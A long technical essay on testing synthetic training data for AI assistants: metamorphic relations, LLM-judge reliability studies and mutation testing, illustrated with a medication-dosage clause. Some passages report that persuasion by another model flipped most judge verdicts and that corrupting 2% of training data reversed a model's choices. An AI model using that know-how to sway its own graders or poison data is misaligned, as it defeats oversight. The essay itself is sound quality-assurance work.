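Moving the line exposes all four wrong rules in the table, whereas rephrasing, the easiest relation to automate, exposes none. The move doesn't change the words in the conversation, so a model that simply reacts to the word "clinicians" will fail the test.

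Relations 3 and 4 should also specify the direction of the change. If they required only that the two answers differ, a dataset with swapped preference pairs would pass all four tests even though it reverses the clause.

A tester still needs a judge to find the caution in each response, but the judge's task is easier because it does not have to decide whether the caution belongs there.

Relations can also test cases that the clause leaves open, such as whether "You assist staff at St Mary's Hospital" identifies the users as clinicians. Whichever reading is right, the answer should not depend on the hospital's name. If the dataset gives full detail at St Mary's and the caution at St Luke's, the tester can report an error before anyone settles the ambiguity.

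When a judge applies a policy or constitution, a small change of wording can legitimately change the verdict, so rephrasing is risky even when two versions seem equivalent. For example, "What's the maximum dose of paracetamol?" and "How much paracetamol can I safely take?" seem to ask the same thing, but on a hospital site the second sounds like a patient's question, which the clause does not cover. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of LLM judges, avoids paraphrases for this reason.

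### Comparing rates

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Zheng and colleagues note that some variation can remain even when the model always picks its most probable next token. This variation makes comparing one answer with one follow-up answer unreliable. If a pipeline includes the caution in 80% of its answers to a question, two answers to the identical prompt will differ on whether they include it 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and a test that compares single answers would falsely report a violation each time.

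The solution is to sample many answers to each version and compare rates. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a review of the field, calls this statistical metamorphic testing. *Systematic Testing of Genetic Algorithms* (2018) applies it to programs that search for solutions partly at random, using a hypothesis test to decide whether two sets of outputs differ by more than chance would explain.

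For example, suppose 97 of 100 answers to the original question include the caution, but only 80 of 100 answers to the reworded question do. The difference of 17 percentage points has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A tester can also make many follow-ups from one source. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) repeatedly alters a tax return, concentrating on the versions whose results deviate most from what the relation requires. To gain confidence that no failures remain, it tests whether follow-ups pass with at least a chosen probability.

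The bound for a clean sample also applies here. If the caution is still present after each of 300 random rewordings of the nurse's question, the violation rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This holds only for rewordings from the same source, so if a model writes them all in polite, complete sentences, the bound does not cover a question like "para max dose?? im a nurse".

### Editing one clause and regenerating the data

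The system under test can also be the whole pipeline, with the specification as its input and the dataset as its output. The tester edits one clause, runs the pipeline again, and checks that the relevant examples change while the others stay the same.

This is also a construction, but similar methods exist in other fields. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) tests complete document-processing workflows on the principle that changing the file format should not change the substance of the result. *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent* (2025) is closer to the method described here. It rewrites the description of a programming task in several equivalent ways, and a separate step checks that each version keeps the original meaning.

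The simplest test of this kind rewords a clause without changing its meaning. *LGMT* (2026) rewrites rules in logically equivalent forms and checks whether a model reasoning from them reverses its conclusion. For the dosage clause, a tester could put the clinician exception first and the general rule second. If unverified nurses then get the caution less often, the pipeline is sensitive to sentence order. A likely cause is the step where a model condenses the specification into principles.

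The other kind of edit changes the meaning. Suppose that a developer deletes the exception for clinicians. The clause's last sentence, about users' claims, refers to the exception, so the developer deletes that too. The caution is now required in all four cases. These invented results come from 500 records per case before the edit and 500 after it:

| Operator identifies clinicians | User claims to be a clinician | Caution before edit | Caution after edit | Expected change |
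|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 97% | 96% | None |
| No | Yes | 95% | 88% | None |
| Yes | No | 4% | 95% | Large rise |
| Yes | Yes | 5% | 61% | Large rise |

The first row is fine, as far as 500 records can show. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 1.3.

The 7-point fall in the second row is a problem because the edit should have had no effect on this case, and the fall is four times its standard error. Deleting the last sentence probably caused it. The edited clause still requires the caution but no longer includes the instruction to ignore users' claims, so the generating model sometimes falls back on trusting nurses.

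The last row also shows a fault. Its rate rose by 56 points, so a test that checked only for a large rise would pass it. But the rate should be close to the one in the row above, because the edited clause treats the two cases alike. The generating model apparently still drops the caution when the operator and user agree that the user is a clinician.

The tester should make the same comparison for the other clauses, because an edit about medicines could affect how the assistant handles privacy, for example. A specification with 50 clauses and four cases per clause gives 200 comparisons. If the tester counts as real any difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, about ten will look real when nothing has changed. Requiring a difference of about 3.7 standard errors reduces the chance of one or more false alarms to around 5%. The second row would still pass this threshold,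 but smaller side effects would be missed.

These calculations assume that the records are independent, but records from the same scenario are not. Running the pipeline twice on the unedited specification is a useful control because it shows how much the rates vary without an edit.

The tester also has to choose how much to regenerate. Keeping the old prompts and regenerating only the responses takes less compute and lets the tester compare each pair directly, but it would miss faults in the earlier steps. For example, with the exception gone, the model that invents scenarios may rarely write about clinicians, and the bottom two rows of the table could almost disappear from the dataset. A full rerun on a few scenarios would reveal this, as long as the tester counts the records in each row as well as the cautions.

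*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) recommends starting with five to ten metamorphic relations, rerunning them whenever the model or prompt changes, and watching for a shift in the failure rate. This suits a data pipeline because a new version of the generating model can alter a dataset even when nobody has changed the specification.

### How many alarms are real

Cho and colleagues give the best evidence on how well metamorphic relations work with language models. They collected 191 relations from 44 papers and tested 36 of them on three models (GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Nous Hermes 2). The tasks were question answering, sentiment analysis, identifying how two things in a text are related, and deciding whether one statement follows from another. The models violated the relations in an average of 18% of more than 561,000 tests. The rate for individual relations ranged from almost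 zero to 80%.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which describes the software behind the study, gives an example of a real fault. The input was a statement that a cirque is the area where a glacier forms, followed by a question about which features glaciers form. GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown", because the text did not name any. After the tool inserted extra spaces into the input, the model answered "cirque".

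The researchers inspected a sample of violations by hand (the paper reports both 937 and 967 as its size) and found that about 62% were real faults. The sample took up to three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so 62% is not an estimate for all violations. The false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task, so it is worth checking a few dozen alarms from each relation before relying on it.

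Faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. One transformation was supposed to add a typo that readers could still understand, but it turned "capital" into "apitpul". Others changed the input too little to alter the correct answer, even though the relation required a different one.

Comparing the outputs caused most of the other false alarms. The tool used a small language model that scored how similar two answers were, and sometimes scored "unknown" and a longer non-answer as different even though they meant the same thing. Some questions also had several right answers. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

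Both problems would affect the dosage tests. A rewording might turn "maximum dose" into "usual dose", or the judge might overlook a caution phrased in unusual words. Only one violation in the sample came from a relation that made no sense for its input, so the relations were mostly sound and the problems came from how they were carried out.

Rerunning a failed test does not reliably separate false alarms from real faults. The researchers took about 99,000 groups of inputs that had failed once and ran each of them nine more times. In 62% of the groups, the relation broke in at least six of the ten runs, and they conclude that randomness is not a major concern. That seems a little generous, since the other 38% failed in five runs or fewer. More importantly, false alarms were about as persistent as real faults, with 23% of false alarms and 21% of real faults failing all ten times. Among false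 alarms caused by a bad change to the input, 46% failed all ten times, because the bad input stayed the same in every run.

### When both outputs are wrong

A relation can also hold when it should raise an alarm, because two wrong answers may be consistent with each other. Cho and colleagues could measure how often this happens because their datasets included correct answers to the source inputs:

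| | Relation holds | Relation breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Source answer correct | 53% | 11% |
| Source answer wrong | 27% | 10% |

The source answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, and the relation held in nearly three-quarters of those. A model that answers incorrectly about a passage will often make the same mistake on a paraphrase of it. In 11% of all tests, the relation failed although the source answer was correct. Some of these are false alarms, but others are faults in the follow-up answer, which a check of the source answer alone would have missed.

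This weakness is probably worse for synthetic training data. A pipeline applies the same templates and principles to thousands of records, so its faults tend to be systematic. If a template makes the assistant trust every user, the assistant will do so before and after any rewording, and an invariance test will miss the fault. Even a dataset containing only refusals satisfies every invariance relation.

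Directional relations help catch consistent errors, as the table of wrong rules suggests, because a wrong rule rarely changes the output in the right direction when it should change. A few minimum functionality tests also help. For the dosage clause, a person could write ten cases for each row of the four-row table and confirm the required response by hand. The relations then extend the test to thousands of variations on those cases.

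### Changing the record to test the judge

An LLM judge is also a system with inputs and outputs, so the same method can test it. The input is a training record and the output is a verdict. For the dosage clause, a tester might use these relations:

- Add blank lines to the response. The verdict should stay the same.
- Delete the caution from a conforming answer to an unverified user. The verdict should change from pass to fail.
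- Take an answer with full clinical detail on a pharmacy site and add "The users are clinicians" to the system prompt. The verdict should change from fail to pass.

The third relation leaves the response unchanged. A judge that ignores the system prompt can't apply the clause, so it will give the same verdict both times.

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe a tool from the research organization RAND that automates tests like the first two. It changes the layout of a response, paraphrases it, lengthens or shortens it, submits it again unchanged, or rewrites it so that the correct verdict is reversed. They tested four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. These are the judges' average scores, in percent, on three sets of responses:

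| Change to the response | Persuade (student essays) | HarmBench (harmful content) | FORTRESS (security risks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout only (three tests) | 35.0, 52.5, 40.0 | 61.7, 55.0, 50.0 | 72.5, 82.5, 80.0 |
| Paraphrase | 60.0 | 71.7 | 57.5 |
| No change | 37.5 | 68.2 | 83.3 |
| Correct verdict reversed | Not tested | 63.3 | 50.0 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than paraphrases do, though the results for unchanged text make this doubtful. Extra blank lines and spaces should not matter, and the scores on the first two sets are poor. But on the student essays, the judges scored 37.5% when the text was unchanged, lower than on two of the three layout tests. On FORTRESS, the judges did better on all three layout tests than on paraphrases.

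The scoring may explain part of this. The scores measure agreement with a target label, so a judge that consistently gives the wrong grade also looks unreliable. The essays are also graded from 1 to 6, which makes an exact match harder than on a yes-or-no question.

The samples are also very small, at ten items from each of these sets. If a judge gets five out of ten right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Dev and colleagues call the results preliminary. The results are better evidence that the tool can find problems in judges than that any particular judge has them.

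The most worrying result for a data filter is in the last row, where the judges recognized only half of the reversed responses on FORTRESS. A filter with that weakness would let many violations through, even if its verdicts were stable. Mutation testing also uses deliberately planted violations, to measure a whole set of checks.

### How stable verdicts are

*Jagged Judges* has larger samples, with nine models and 14 judging tasks on topics such as safety, toxicity and political bias. It measures how often a judge departs from its first verdict. Three of its tests add no new information. They repeat the same prompt ten times, add a random 64-character string that the judge should ignore, or reverse the order of two arguments. Averaged over the three tests, the models changed their verdicts 2% to 9% of the time.

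Most of this instability had little to do with the changes. The per-model results imply an average of 4.9% for identical prompts and 6.8% with the random string, so the string accounts for only about two percentage points. Without the identical repeats, a tester would have attributed the full 6.8% to the string.

Arguing with the judge changed its verdicts much more often. Scripted objections changed 25% to 71% of verdicts, and attempts at persuasion by another language model changed 62% to 91%. Where the correct verdict was known, most successful objections moved the judge away from it. A judge that filters training data normally gives one verdict and gets no reply, so these numbers mostly don't apply to it, but they would matter in a pipeline that let the drafting model contest a rejection.

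The researchers chose borderline items for most tasks, so a typical dataset would probably show fewer changes than the 2% to 9% they found. But on five-point scales, they generally counted a change only if the score moved by at least two points. A filter that requires 9 out of 10 can reverse its decision when the score moves by one, so a developer should measure stability with the pipeline's own threshold.

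Repeating every judgment ten times would be expensive. In the study, agreement among the nine judges' first verdicts predicted which items would be unstable under pressure better than repeating one judge did, with an average correlation strength of 0.59 compared with 0.42. Records that split a panel are therefore good candidates for human review.

Stability is still no substitute for accuracy. A judge that passes every record never changes its verdict.

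### Relations that fit the criterion

A fixed list of relations, like RAND's, doesn't work well when judges measure different things. Adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage. Under the dosage clause, adding clinical detail is right in a hospital but wrong on a pharmacy site.

In *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026), an AI agent designs the metamorphic relations for each judge. The agent reads the judge's criterion, its code and some example inputs, and works out which abilities the judge needs. It then writes recipes, each pairing a change to the text with the expected effect on the score, and generates test cases from each recipe.

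In one recipe for a toxicity judge, the agent adds belittling remarks without swear words to a neutral text. The expected relation is:

s_augmented ≥ s_base − ε

Here s is the toxicity score and ε is a small allowance for random variation. The relation is rather weak, because a judge that does not detect the insult will give both texts the same score and pass. To catch this failure, the tester would have to require the score to rise.

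Automatically generated tests can be invalid, and Ludwick and Hsiao separate three ways in which this can happen. For the dosage clause, the failures might look like this:

| Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| A: the recipe agrees with the criterion | The recipe requires that more clinical detail never lowers the score, which is wrong for a pharmacy |
| Z: the case carries out the recipe | The recipe is to delete the caution, but the model removes one sentence and leaves "take less if you are very slight" |
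| I: the expected relation applies to this case | The model adds "The users are clinicians" to a prompt that already identifies them as doctors, so the verdict should not change |

A case is valid (J) only if it meets all three conditions. The chain rule of probability gives the share of valid cases:

Pr(J) = Pr(A) × Pr(Z | A) × Pr(I | A, Z)

The vertical bar means "given", so Pr(Z | A) is the share of cases that carry out their recipe, among those whose recipe was sound. For SANE, the calculation is:

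0.812 × 0.708 × 0.987 ≈ 0.57

The agent wrote 133 recipes, which would give 1,330 cases at ten each. Of these recipes, 108 agreed with the criterion, which left 1,080 cases. The agent carried out the recipe in about 765 of those, and the expected relation applied to about 755. The largest loss came when the agent tried to make the change the recipe described, which was also the most common source of false alarms for Cho and colleagues. A developer who wants better tests should probably start by improving these edits.

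Ludwick and Hsiao also ran RAND's tool with the same generating model, Claude Opus 5, for comparison. The tool's recipes agreed with the criterion less often (0.714), but its cases followed them more often (0.860). Overall, about 61% of its cases were valid, compared with 57% of SANE's.

SANE's advantage was therefore in quantity, and its size depends heavily on how many invalid cases a tester will tolerate. A recipe and its cases form a test family, which counted as validated if at least six of ten cases were valid. Across five judges, SANE produced 77 validated families and RAND's tool produced 21. If all ten cases had to be valid, the numbers fell to 22 and 14. Under the looser rule, 31 of SANE's families and 10 of RAND's exposed at least one fault in a judge. Under the stricter rule, only 8 and 7 did.

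The validity figures also come from a language model. GPT-5.2 judged each question three separate times and the majority verdict stood. No person checked the results, and the three verdicts can easily share a mistake because they come from the same model.

There is better evidence that the tests reflect how well a judge performs, at least for faithfulness (whether a summary is true to its source). Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judge models by how often they passed SANE's tests, and by how well they separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in a human-labeled set. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.852, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For RAND's tests it was 0.100, because most of the judges passed them at similarly high rates.

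This is encouraging for a developer who has to choose a judge and can't afford many human labels. But Ludwick and Hsiao could make this comparison only for faithfulness, which does not involve an exception that depends on who is speaking. For a clause like the one on dosage, a developer would still need some human-labeled records to check whether the judge that passes the most relations is also the most accurate.

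## Mutation testing of the checks, the pipeline and the evaluations

Suppose a developer has written properties and metamorphic relations for the dosage data, chosen a judge, and seen every check pass. Either the data is good or the checks are too weak to find its faults. To tell which, the developer can plant faults and count how many the checks find.

### Why small faults might be enough

Nobody can plant every possible fault. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) introduced an argument, based on two premises, for planting only small ones.

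The first premise is that programmers are competent, so a faulty program is usually close to a correct one. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, take this to mean that a few small changes to the program's text would fix it. The second premise, called the coupling effect, is that tests good enough to catch all the simple errors will also catch more complex ones.

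Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, give the logic in a more exact form. Let P be the program and Φ the set of programs close to it. The tester looks for a set of inputs D that meets two conditions:

- P gives the right output for every input in D.
- Any program in Φ that behaves differently from P gives a different output from P on at least one input in D.

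If the programmer is competent, Φ contains a correct program, Q. P and Q agree on D because both give the right outputs there. By the second condition, any program in Φ that behaves differently from P disagrees with it somewhere on D. Q must therefore behave the same as P everywhere, so P is correct. Φ is normally enormous, but if the coupling effect holds, the tester only has to rule out the mutants, the programs closest to P.

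Budd and colleagues proved that this works for decision tables, which list conditions and the actions that follow from them. The dosage clause is a small decision table:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator identifies users as clinicians | Yes | No |
| User claims to be a clinician | Either | Either |
| Response | Full clinical detail | Standard range, plus what would change it |

There are four mutants, each replacing one "either" with "yes" or "no". Tests must cover all four of the clause's cases to kill them all. For instance, if rule 2 applied only to users who make no claim, only the case of the unverified nurse would reveal the change. By the theorem, tests that kill these four mutants also rule out every other complete and consistent table with the same conditions and actions, including "believe the user".

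The reduction in tests is larger for bigger tables. A table with n conditions and m rules has at most 2nm mutants, and each needs at most one test. Ten conditions and five rules would therefore need at most 100 tests, compared with 1,024 to cover every possible input.

The proof assumes that every rule leads to a different set of actions, and Budd and colleagues show with a counterexample that this assumption can't simply be dropped. A behavioral specification in which five different rules all end in a refusal would violate it.

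For ordinary programs, the evidence for coupling comes mostly from experiments that combine small faults. Jia and Harman describe an experiment by Jeff Offutt in which tests designed to kill mutants with one change killed over 99% of mutants with two or three. One explanation, from the textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), is that a complex fault is equivalent to several small ones, so a test that catches one small fault will also catch the combination unless the others mask it.

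One fault could easily mask another in a data pipeline. If a template makes the assistant trust everyone who claims to be a nurse, and a faulty judge rejects every answer that lacks a caution, the judge will delete the template's bad records. The remaining answers to nurses look fine, but the judge has also deleted so many answers to real clinicians that the exception for them has disappeared from the data.

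The first premise is harder to defend. Shape of Code's *Mutation testing its days in the limelight are over* (2021) raises the concern that planted changes in ordinary code may not represent the mistakes programmers make. For a specification, it is also unclear what "close" means. Replacing "operator" with "user" in the dosage clause changes only one word, but it changes the required response in half of the clause's cases. Still, *Fault-Based Testing* argues that testers can find the method useful without fully accepting either premise, as long as they remember that their conclusions depend on which faults they planted.

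### Kills, scores and equivalent mutants

Before planting anything, the tester confirms that the original program passes its tests. A test then kills a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original's. Some mutants can never be killed because they behave exactly like the original, despite the change to their text. These are equivalent mutants, and the score leaves them out:

mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

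*Fault-Based Testing* works through an example with a program that converts line endings between operating systems. Seven tests kill one of four mutants, for a score of 25%. One survivor is equivalent to the original program, and excluding it raises the score to 33%. The other two survive because no test uses a file that mixes two kinds of line ending.

Adding that file killed only one of them. The last mutant survived because the original program mishandled mixed files in the same way. One of the authors had used the program regularly and believed it was correct. Comparing a mutant with the original can't reveal a fault they share, so testers still need an oracle that checks the output itself.

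A mutant that almost every test kills is also of little use. Replacing all the dosage answers with random letters, for example, would give a high score to nearly any set of checks.

### Three things to mutate

For behavioral data, a developer can plant faults at three stages. These uses are constructions by analogy, although parts of each exist elsewhere.

| What the developer changes | What this tests | What counts as a kill |
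|---|---|---|
| Individual records | Filters and judges | The check flags the faulty record |
| The specification or a pipeline step | Checks on the dataset | A check that passes the normal dataset fails the mutated one |
| The training data, followed by training | Final evaluations | Models trained on normal and mutated data score differently, by more than chance explains |

The time and compute required rise steeply from the first row to the last. Planting bad records takes minutes, but the use in the last row requires training several models for every mutant.

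Mutating a specification is an old idea. Jia and Harman list studies that mutated network protocols and security policies. A security policy is fairly similar to the dosage clause, since both determine who may receive what.

### Six mutants of the dosage clause

A mutation operator is a rule for making mutants, and has nothing to do with the operator who deploys the assistant. Here are six for the dosage clause:

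| Mutation operator | Mutated clause | Cases whose required response changes |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the exception | Everyone gets the range and the caution | Both cases with identified clinicians |
| Change the trigger | The user's claim triggers the exception, and the operator's statement does not | The two cases where operator and user differ |
| Add a trigger | Either the operator's statement or the user's claim triggers the exception | Only the unverified user who claims to be a clinician |
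| Swap the responses | Identified clinicians get the caution, and everyone else gets full detail | All four |
| Widen a term | "Clinicians" becomes "people who work in healthcare" | None of the four, but hospital receptionists now get full detail |
| Delete the clarification | The sentence about users' claims is gone | None |

If the developer tests only the cases where operator and user agree, the tests kill the dropped exception and the swapped responses but miss both mutants that trust the user. The score excludes the last mutant because it is equivalent, so it is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Testing all four cases raises it to 80%. To kill the mutant with the wider term, the developer needs a new case, such as a system prompt saying that the users are hospital receptionists.

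Whether the last mutant is equivalent depends on who reads the clause. The exception already refers only to the operator's system prompt, so a person applying the clause literally would reach the same answer without the final sentence. But a language model generating data from the clause may still need the reminder. It makes sense to leave this mutant out of the score and treat it as a metamorphic relation, under which removing the sentence shouldn't change the dataset.

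Some mutants do the reverse, changing the clause's meaning but not the data. The pipeline may never generate scenarios with identified clinicians, so dropping their exception has no effect. That mutant isn't equivalent and belongs in the score, because it has exposed a gap in coverage. Alternatively, the generating model may ignore the mutated clause and keep adding cautions as before. In that case, no fault has reached the data, and it would be unfair to count the mutant against the checks. Reading a few dozen records from each mutated dataset should show which has happened.

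No general procedure can find every equivalent mutant of a program, and sorting them by hand has long been one of the main obstacles to using mutation testing. Meta's Automated Compliance Hardening tool, which plants faults such as messages reaching the wrong audience, uses a language model to identify equivalent mutants. The model's judgments had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.47, so it missed over half of the equivalent mutants. Simple preprocessing, such as stripping comments from the code, raised these figures to 0.95 and 0.96. A specification has no comments to strip. For the dosage clause, a developer can write out the required response in each case and compare, but this wouldn't work for a clause about tone.

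### Estimating how many violations remain

The easiest faults to plant are single bad records. The developer copies some conforming records, replaces the answers with ones that break the clause, and mixes the altered copies into the dataset with a hidden tag before the filter runs. RAND's tests that reverse the correct verdict work on the same principle.

The filter's catch rate on these records also gives an estimate of how many real violations it missed. Suppose the developer plants 200 violations and the filter catches 150, or 75%. It also catches 60 real ones. If real violations are as easy to find as planted ones, those 60 are 75% of the real total:

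real violations = 60 / (150 / 200) = 80

The filter has therefore missed about 20. Chance alone gives this estimate a 95% range of about 8 to 32. Someone also has to confirm that the 60 are real, since the filter's false alarms could far outnumber them.

The assumption of equal difficulty matters much more than chance does. The same 60 catches are compatible with very different totals:

| Share of real violations the filter catches | Estimated real total | Estimated number remaining |
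|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67 | 7 |
| 75% | 80 | 20 |
| 50% | 120 | 60 |
| 30% | 200 | 140 |

Planted violations will often be too easy to detect. A model asked to write a bad answer for the nurse may produce three paragraphs on intravenous dosing, while a real violation might be an otherwise sensible answer that leaves out one line about liver disease.

Calculating the catch rate separately for each type of violation improves the estimate of how many the filter missed. Suppose the filter caught 90 of 100 planted blatant violations and 60 of 100 planted subtle ones, an overall rate of 75%. If it also caught 60 real violations, the overall rate gives an estimated total of 60 / 0.75 = 80, of which 20 remain. But if 18 of those 60 were blatant and 42 were subtle, the separate rates give estimated totals of 18 / 0.9 = 20 and 42 / 0.6 = 70. That makes 90 real violations, of which 30 remain.

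The best test of the assumption is to run the filter on real violations that people found without it, perhaps while reviewing earlier versions of the dataset. If the filter catches 22 of 40, its rate on real violations is 55%. The gap between this and 75% is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance, and the estimate of remaining violations rises from 20 to 49. Violations that the filter found can't be used for this test, because it catches all of them by definition.

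A weaker test is to mix planted and real violations and ask reviewers to pick out the planted ones. If they can, the planted violations differ in some visible way that might also help the filter catch them. Even if reviewers can't tell the two kinds apart, a judge may still catch one more easily than the other.

More realistic faults would also help. Meta's engineers write a plain-text description of a problem that worries them, and a language model generates a specific matching fault. A developer could similarly ask for "an answer that a tired pharmacist might approve but that omits one factor", then check that the result breaks the clause.

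*Fault-Based Testing* calls the assumptions behind such estimates "troubling" but still prefers an estimate with known weaknesses to a guess. That seems right if the developer reports the range and doesn't treat 20 as a measurement. The developer must also remove every planted record before training, because in the experiment by Baines and colleagues, corrupting 2% of the data was enough to reverse most of a model's choices.

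### Mutating the pipeline

A filter that catches every bad record can still miss faults in the dataset as a whole. To test the checks on the whole dataset, the developer changes the clause or a pipeline step, generates a small dataset, and runs the checks on it. With 100 records per run for each of the four cases, six mutants and two unmodified control runs would take 3,200 records.

Reasoning through the dosage pipeline gives these expected results for three checks:

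| Mutant | Judge that reads the original clause | Judge that reads the pipeline's extracted principle | Count of records in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the exception | Kills | Misses | Misses |
| Add the user's claim as a trigger | Kills | Misses | Misses |
| Remove scenarios where operator and user differ | Misses | Misses | Kills |
| Leave temporary instructions in the system prompt | Misses | Misses | Misses |

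The second judge misses both changes to the clause because its principle comes from the mutated version, the same mistake as in Canedo's racetrack test. Planting a fault in the clause quickly shows whether a pipeline has this problem.

No check in the table kills the last mutant, so the developer needs another one, and a simple search for the temporary text would be enough. Surviving mutants are often more useful than the mutation score because each one is an example of a fault that the checks would currently miss.

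Dataset checks may be unable to detect some deletions. Kutasov and colleagues deleted the response rewrite and found the damage by training a model and then testing it. Such mutants belong to the third use.

### Kills when training is random

Researchers have planted faults in training data for years, mostly with small image classifiers. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) measures the quality of test sets this way. It duplicates training examples, changes labels, deletes data, shuffles it or adds noise, then retrains the model. It also removes or adds layers in the training program, and uses a separate set of mutations on models that are already trained.

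Their first problem was that kills were too easy. If one wrong answer from the mutant counts as a kill, almost any large test set will kill almost any mutant. They therefore counted kills separately for each class:

score = total classes killed, summed over mutants / (number of mutants × number of classes)

If a test set exposes a mutant's errors on three of the ten digits in a handwritten-digit model, it gets 3/10 for that mutant. Ma and colleagues also excluded mutants with very high error rates. They said their mutations were not meant to simulate human mistakes.

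There is a more basic problem, which is that training is random. Two models trained on identical data give different answers to some inputs, so a difference between the original and a mutant may have nothing to do with the planted fault. Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021), in *DeepCrime*, handle this by training the original and the mutant 20 times each. They count the mutant as killed only if the two groups' accuracies differ with p < 0.05 and an effect size of at least 0.5. The effect size is Cohen's d:

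d = difference between the group means / pooled standard deviation

Here is an invented example for the dosage clause. A developer trains five models on the normal data and five on data where some answers wrongly trust nurses, then measures how often each model gives unverified nurses the caution:

| Training run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data | 94% | 91% | 95% | 92% | 93% | 93.0% |
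| Mutated data | 90% | 93% | 88% | 91% | 89% | 90.2% |

In the second run, the model trained on faulty data did better. A developer who trained only that pair would conclude the fault was harmless. Across all five runs, d is about 1.6 and an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the evaluation kills the mutant.

Cohen's d measures the size of a difference relative to the variation between training runs, not how much it matters to users. If runs vary little, a trivial difference can count as a kill, so it's sensible to also set a minimum difference in percentage points.

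Humbatova and colleagues also based their mutations on real faults. They derived 35 mutation operators from bug reports, online questions and developer interviews in three earlier studies, and implemented 24 of them. Several have obvious counterparts in behavioral data. Changing labels resembles swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in preference pairs. Removing data from the rarer classes resembles a filter that discards most of the records for one case. Giving similar inputs different labels resembles a dataset that gives conflicting answers to two nearly identical nurses.

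Many of these mutations have an adjustable strength, such as the share of data to delete. Their tool searches for the weakest version that the tests can still detect. It tries the most extreme setting first, then repeatedly halves the range. In one of their examples, accuracy on the training set reveals any deletion above 5%, but the test set reveals only deletions above 25%. They use the training set as the reference because a model is most sensitive to the data it learned from. With a maximum deletion of 99%, the test set's score is:

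(0.99 − 0.25) / (0.99 − 0.05) = 0.74 / 0.94 ≈ 0.79

For behavioral data, the detection threshold is probably more useful than the mutation score because it is easy to understand and act on. To find it, a developer could corrupt half of the answers to unverified nurses, train several models on the data, and repeat with half as many corrupted answers each time the evaluation detects the errors. The developer might find that the evaluation detects them only when at least 12% of those answers are wrong.

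Some evaluations would have no threshold. For example, conversations about the charter could not distinguish the models that Baines and colleagues trained with corrupted data from those they trained without it.

When a mutant survives, the developer can add tests that target it. *DeepMetis* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) automated this for classifiers of handwritten digits and for models that predict where an eye is looking. The new tests improved the test sets' ability to detect mutants by 63% on average. To imitate an unknown fault, the researchers left one mutant out while generating the tests, and the enlarged test set detected it 82% of the time. This is encouraging, but the omitted mutant came from the same tool as the others, so a real unknown fault might differ from them more.

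### Do the mutants resemble real faults?

High scores on planted faults matter only if the tests also find real ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) made the first direct comparison of planted and real faults for neural networks. Its 86 real faults came from four public collections, and each fault had both a faulty and a corrected version. CleanML supplied 19 faults in training data, and DeepFD, DeepLocalize and defect4ML supplied 25, 18 and 24 faults in training programs, respectively.

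Real faults of this kind are hard to obtain. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) studied how real the faults in such collections are and could reproduce only 52% of those they examined.

For each fault, the 2025 study made two kinds of mutant from the corrected version. One kind, made with DeepCrime, changes the data or program before training. The other changes the weights, neurons or layers of a trained model. The researchers trained each version five times and calculated a killing probability for every test input. The killing probability is the share of the five runs in which the original model is right and the mutant is wrong.

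Let m(t) be that probability for a mutant on test input t, and f(t) the probability for the real fault. Coupling strength measures how far the tests that kill the mutant also detect the real fault:

coupling = Σ min(m(t), f(t)) / Σ m(t)

Overlap, or intersection over union, also penalizes a mutant for missing tests that detect the real fault:

overlap = Σ min(m(t), f(t)) / Σ max(m(t), f(t))

For example, suppose three tests have these killing probabilities:

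| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutant | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Real fault | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The minimums sum to 1.0, the mutant's probabilities to 1.4, and the maximums to 2.8, so coupling is 1.0/1.4 = 0.71 and overlap is 1.0/2.8 = 0.36. Tests that kill this mutant are fairly likely to detect the real fault, but someone writing tests to kill the mutant would have no reason to write test 3, which detects the real fault every time.

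Mutants made before training resembled the real faults more. This table shows how many of the 86 faults each kind of mutant matched best, by median score:

| Kind of mutant | Coupling | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Made before training | 56 | 64 |
| Made after training, default strength | 9 | 1 |
| Made after training, mild to extreme strength | 21 | 21 |

The researchers counted ties as wins for the mutants made before training, which slightly inflates their results. But statistical tests on the underlying scores showed the same advantage (p < 0.001), with effect sizes from 0.47 to 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 counts as large.

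In absolute terms, most types of mutation made before training had a median coupling of only 0.5 to about 0.6, and a median overlap of about 0.15 to 0.25. Even the better mutants usually failed in a very different pattern from the real fault, so a test set could kill all of them and still miss many real faults.

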